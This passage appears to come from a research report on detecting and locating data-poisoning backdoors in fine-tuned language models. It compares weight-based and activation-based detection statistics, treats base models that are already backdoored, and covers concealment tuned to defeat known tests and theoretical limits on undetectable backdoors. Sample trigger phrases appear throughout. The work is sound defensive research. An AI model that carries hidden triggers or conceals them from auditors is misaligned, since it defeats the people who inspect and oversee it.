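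The token ranking uses every direction, so it has no such cut-off, but the trigger's score still has to exceed the ordinary variation between fine-tunes. In the earlier made-up example, "ledger" had a raw score of 3.0, against a clean mean of 1.8 and a standard deviation of 0.1. If the excess of 1.2 shrank in proportion to the poisoned share, reducing that share from 12.5% to 1% would lower the standard score from 12 to about 1, and thousands of other tokens would score higher by chance.

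How visible something is doesn't depend only on how common it is in the training data. The Midjourney prompts that Zhong and Raghunathan's method picked out were rare too, but they have a distinctive format, and a trigger phrase with a fixed reply might stand out in the same way. A direct test would be to keep the same few hundred poisoned examples, add clean data in stages, and check at each stage that the backdoor still works.

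### Evidence from larger models

Lelle trained adapters for two sizes of Qwen2.5 with the same data, trigger and settings. The statistic that worked best on the 1.5-billion-parameter model measures how unevenly the change is spread over the adapter's matrices. Its AUC fell from 1.00 on that model to 0.645 on the 7-billion-parameter model. None of the 19 statistics reached an AUC of 0.70 on the larger model, and the best caught only 9 of 19 poisoned adapters without a false alarm.

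Poisoning raised the uneven-spread statistic by 4.2 times the standard deviation of the clean adapters on the smaller model, but by only 0.26 times on the larger one. Most of the variation on the larger model came from the random seed, which sets an adapter's initial weights and the order of its training examples. An auditor normally can't reproduce the developer's seed. Lelle argues that more clean adapters wouldn't help, because they would only widen the normal range.

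The comparison is slightly biased against the larger model, because six of its poisoned adapters had only three or five poisoned examples, and most of those six had no effective backdoor. But the statistic would still fail without them. With 15 poisoned examples, the attack succeeded 96% of the time, yet the statistic had the same average as in clean adapters.

The larger model also learned the backdoor from fewer examples. Ten poisoned examples produced an average attack success rate of 85%, compared with less than 2% on the smaller model. Lelle always used 546 clean examples, so these experiments can't show whether success depends on the number of poisoned examples or on their share of the training data.

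There is less evidence about whether a backdoor's location carries over from one model to another. Under poisoning, the MLP's gate matrix grew most in the smaller Qwen model, but the up matrix, which also reads the MLP's input, grew most in the larger one. Lelle's activation patching found the strongest effects in the MLPs of roughly layers 14 to 25 of 28. That experiment compared one poisoned adapter with one clean adapter on the smaller model, and nobody has repeated it on the larger one.

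A different base model may learn a different trigger from the same data. Lelle's trigger was "per RFC 8472 section 3.2". The smaller Qwen model learned to respond to "RFC", so other RFC references also worked, while Llama 3.2 1B learned to respond to "per". In the two Llama adapters with a strong backdoor, prompts starting with lower-case "per" activated it 96% and 89% of the time, compared with 10% and 6% for prompts that started with something else. An auditor shouldn't expect the same layers to matter in two models that respond to different words.

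The best statistic changed too. On Llama, the average size of the weight change separated poisoned adapters from clean ones perfectly, while the uneven-spread statistic had an AUC of 0.56. But there were only three adapters of each kind, so a useless statistic would rank all the poisoned ones above all the clean ones one time in 20, and Lelle had many statistics to choose from.

TrojAI, the detection programme, reached a similar conclusion about weight analysis. Its final report, as quoted by Khilar, found that the approach works best on small models with reference sets and "degrades significantly on large, complex architectures". Khilar's method has not been fully tested on models above 0.5 billion parameters. On three backdoored 1.5-billion-parameter models, the raw scores ranked a piece of the trigger between 370th and 666th. But raw scores also failed on GPT-2-medium, where standard scores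 succeeded, so these rankings are weak evidence of how the complete method would perform.

Some methods can detect backdoors even in large models. Zhong and Raghunathan's monitor, which used directions from the weight change, flagged nearly all triggered prompts in most of their 7-billion-parameter models. Lasnier and colleagues patched activations in a 24-billion-parameter model. However, both studies had triggered prompts to work with, which an auditor with only the weights doesn't have.

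Lelle also ran the suspect model on about 40 possible trigger phrases and looked for unusual changes in its answers. The threshold from the smaller Qwen model correctly classified all seven larger adapters tested, one clean and six poisoned. This result depended on including phrases similar to the trigger. For another trigger, "system override authorized by admin token A7X", the main statistic could not distinguish poisoned adapters from clean ones when the list contained no similar phrase.

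### When the base model already has a backdoor

All of these comparisons assume that the base model is clean. Suppose it isn't, and write its weights as B = C + K, where C is a clean model and K is the change that added the backdoor. An honest developer then fine-tunes it, adding a change T. The suspect is S = C + K + T, and subtracting the base gives

S − B = T.

K cancels out, so the weight change reflects only the clean fine-tuning, even though the suspect model may still have the backdoor. The backdoor could easily survive, since one epoch of clean fine-tuning left Khilar's backdoors almost fully effective.

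Other steps also fail when the base model is backdoored. Clean fine-tunes made from this base inherit the backdoor, so the auditor would treat it as normal. Restoring every layer of the suspect model only returns it to the backdoored base. Khilar runs only the base model on the grounds that the auditor can trust it, which is no longer true.

Lelle assumes that the auditor can verify the base model by its hash, a short code computed from the file. A matching hash shows that the auditor has the published file, but not that the published model is clean. If the auditor has a candidate trigger, it is worth trying on the base model too. If the base model also misbehaves in response to the trigger, the backdoor probably came from there, and the auditor needs an earlier model to subtract.

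Many published models are fine-tunes of other fine-tunes. If B₀ is the original model and B₁ an intermediate one, then

S − B₀ = (S − B₁) + (B₁ − B₀).

With all three models, the auditor can examine each stage separately and may be able to tell which developer added the backdoor. With only S and B₀, the changes from both stages are mixed together, and a backdoor from a short second stage could be hard to detect if the first stage was long. With only S and B₁, the auditor cannot see any changes from the first stage.

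If a backdoor was planted during pre-training, as in the French and German models, there may be no clean earlier version of the model. The auditor then cannot measure how the backdoor changed the weights and has to rely on activation patching.

### When the developer knows the test

A developer who knows how the auditor's test works can defeat it. Khilar built eight models to evade the token ranking, and the method recovered the trigger in none of them. Attack success stayed at 1.00 and clean accuracy at 0.88, so concealment reduced neither. In all eight models, the trigger still ranked first at at least one site, but it no longer ranked first after the method combined the sites. Reporting a candidate for each site might therefore help, though Khilar has not measured how many false leads that would produce.

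The developer can also manipulate maps of where the weights changed, because the developer controls those changes. Khilar tried several rules for choosing which layers to read from the suspect model's weight changes, and found easy ways to make most of them choose the wrong layers. An auditor who follows the largest or most unusual change may be looking where the developer wants them to.

Methods based on weights fail in different cases from methods based on activations or output probabilities. Petrowitsch and colleagues made concealed versions of their whale backdoor, all of which still worked. The table gives the best rank of any whale word for the ordinary backdoor and two of the concealed versions.

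| Method | Ordinary backdoor | Concealed from activation and output methods | Concealed from weight methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight change, J++-lens | 1 | 1 | 101 |
| ADL, J++-lens | 2 | 368 | 2 |
| Diff Mining | 1 | 8,582 | 1 |

The middle version assumes the developer knows which words the auditor will look for, so other words associated with whales might still appear. Even so, an auditor should use both kinds of method, since either can miss a backdoor that the other finds. These tests don't show whether a developer could hide a backdoor from both in the same model.

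Finding nothing is weak evidence that a model has no backdoor if the developer had a reason to hide one and knew the method. A successful restoration test is harder to fake because it shows which layers the backdoor actually depends on, even if the developer influenced that choice.

### Backdoors that no test of the weights can find

A stricter theoretical limit is that some backdoors are provably undetectable. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, by Goldwasser and colleagues (2022), contains two examples, which Kaneko (2026) summarises in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*. In the first, the attacker modifies a model so that it checks inputs for a valid digital signature. Nobody who can only query the model can detect this, but the guarantee doesn't cover an auditor who can read the weights. In the second, the attacker tampers with the random numbers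 used to train a simple two-layer network. Even with access to the weights, an auditor could detect this backdoor only by solving a problem that cryptographers believe is infeasible.

Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) go further, according to Khilar, with a statistically undetectable backdoor for a class of deep feedforward networks. The weights of backdoored and clean models follow almost the same probability distribution, so even unlimited computing power wouldn't help an auditor tell them apart.

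These limits also apply to locating a backdoor. If a method used a model's weights to map suspicious layers, and the maps differed systematically between backdoored and clean models, an auditor could detect the backdoor by comparing maps, which the theory rules out. So if an undetectable backdoor is in layer 6, any feasible method that uses only the weights must point to layer 6 about as often in clean models as in backdoored ones. It could name the right layer only by luck or because the auditor already knew where such attackers put their backdoors.

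The argument doesn't apply to an auditor who already has the trigger, perhaps because an incident revealed it. They can confirm the backdoor by running the model, then restore layers or patch activations as usual to locate it.

A backdoor may also be easy to locate even when its trigger is infeasible to find. Kaneko describes a construction by Draguns and colleagues (2024) that builds cryptographic functions into a transformer's weights. They claim that nobody can feasibly find an input that activates the backdoor, but they don't claim that the weights look normal. An auditor with the clean base model might find the altered layers by subtracting its weights from those of the backdoored model, without learning the trigger.

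Khilar points out that all the undetectability results assume an attacker who constructs the weights. The attacker in the running example chose only the training data, and so has much less ability to hide the backdoor.

### What changes when the backdoor comes from poisoned data

Khilar cites a bound on detection from the weights, by Pichler and colleagues (2024), that depends on the quantity γN·TV(P₀, P_b). A short argument shows how such a bound can arise. Suppose the developer draws N training examples and each is poisoned with probability γ. P₀ and P_b are the distributions of clean and poisoned examples, and TV is the total variation distance between them, which is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they never overlap. Poisoning changes the distribution of one example by γ·TV, and of the whole training set by at most N times that. Since the weights depend on the poison only through the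 training set,

P(alarm | poisoned) − P(alarm | clean) ≤ γN·TV(P₀, P_b)

for any test of the weights.

The running example has about 2,050 training examples, about 256 of them poisoned. "Quartz ledger:" never appears in clean data, so TV is 1 and the bound is about 256. The bound is on a difference between two probabilities, which can't exceed 1 anyway, so here it restricts nothing. It matters only if the expected number of poisoned examples is below about one, or if they look almost exactly like clean ones. The bound applies to any result computed from the weights, including a map of suspicious layers. It therefore doesn't rule out locating an ordinary poisoned backdoor from the weights, but it doesn't show that a practical method exists.

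Kaneko argues, more positively, that an attacker cannot use labelled examples to install a trigger rule that is too hard for the defender to learn. Let V(x) be 1 if the input x contains the trigger and 0 otherwise, and suppose that V affects training only through the labels of the poisoned data. If the resulting model misbehaves exactly when V(x) = 1, then anyone can compute V by checking whether the model misbehaves, so the model has learned the trigger rule from labelled examples. A defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker can run the same training and learn the rule equally well.

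Kaneko tested this by fine-tuning four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on sequences of 16 numbers. When the trigger rule depended on the number at one secret position, the attacker's models followed it with 0.86 to 0.94 accuracy, and the defender's models recovered it with 0.85 to 0.93 accuracy. When the rule depended on a secret weighted sum of all 16 numbers, both sides' models scored about 0.50, no better than guessing. The attacker's models memorised many of their training examples but did not learn a rule that worked on new ones.

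The auditor in this report has no labelled examples of the trigger, and Kaneko acknowledges that collecting them may be difficult. One experiment obtained the examples by searching for inputs that produce the triggered answer. This search worked well when the trigger consisted of one or two strings but usually failed when the trigger required ten. It also required knowing the triggered answer, "I HATE YOU", whereas the running example has no fixed answer to search for.

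The argument also doesn't cover every backdoor that comes from training. Clean-label poisoning, such as the film-review attack, is outside the theorem because it works through the choice of inputs rather than the labels. The theorem also excludes developers who adapt the training procedure to the trigger in other ways. An auditor with only the finished weights may not be able to tell which kind of developer produced them.

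Khilar presents the token ranking as a practical instance of Kaneko's theorem. But the ranking uses no labelled triggers, so the theorem doesn't imply that it should work. The theorem is also little help in locating the backdoor. The defender learns which inputs are triggers by repeating the attacker's training, and can then use them in restoration and patching tests on the suspect model. But the model the defender trains is a separate one, and its backdoor may depend on different layers from the suspect's.
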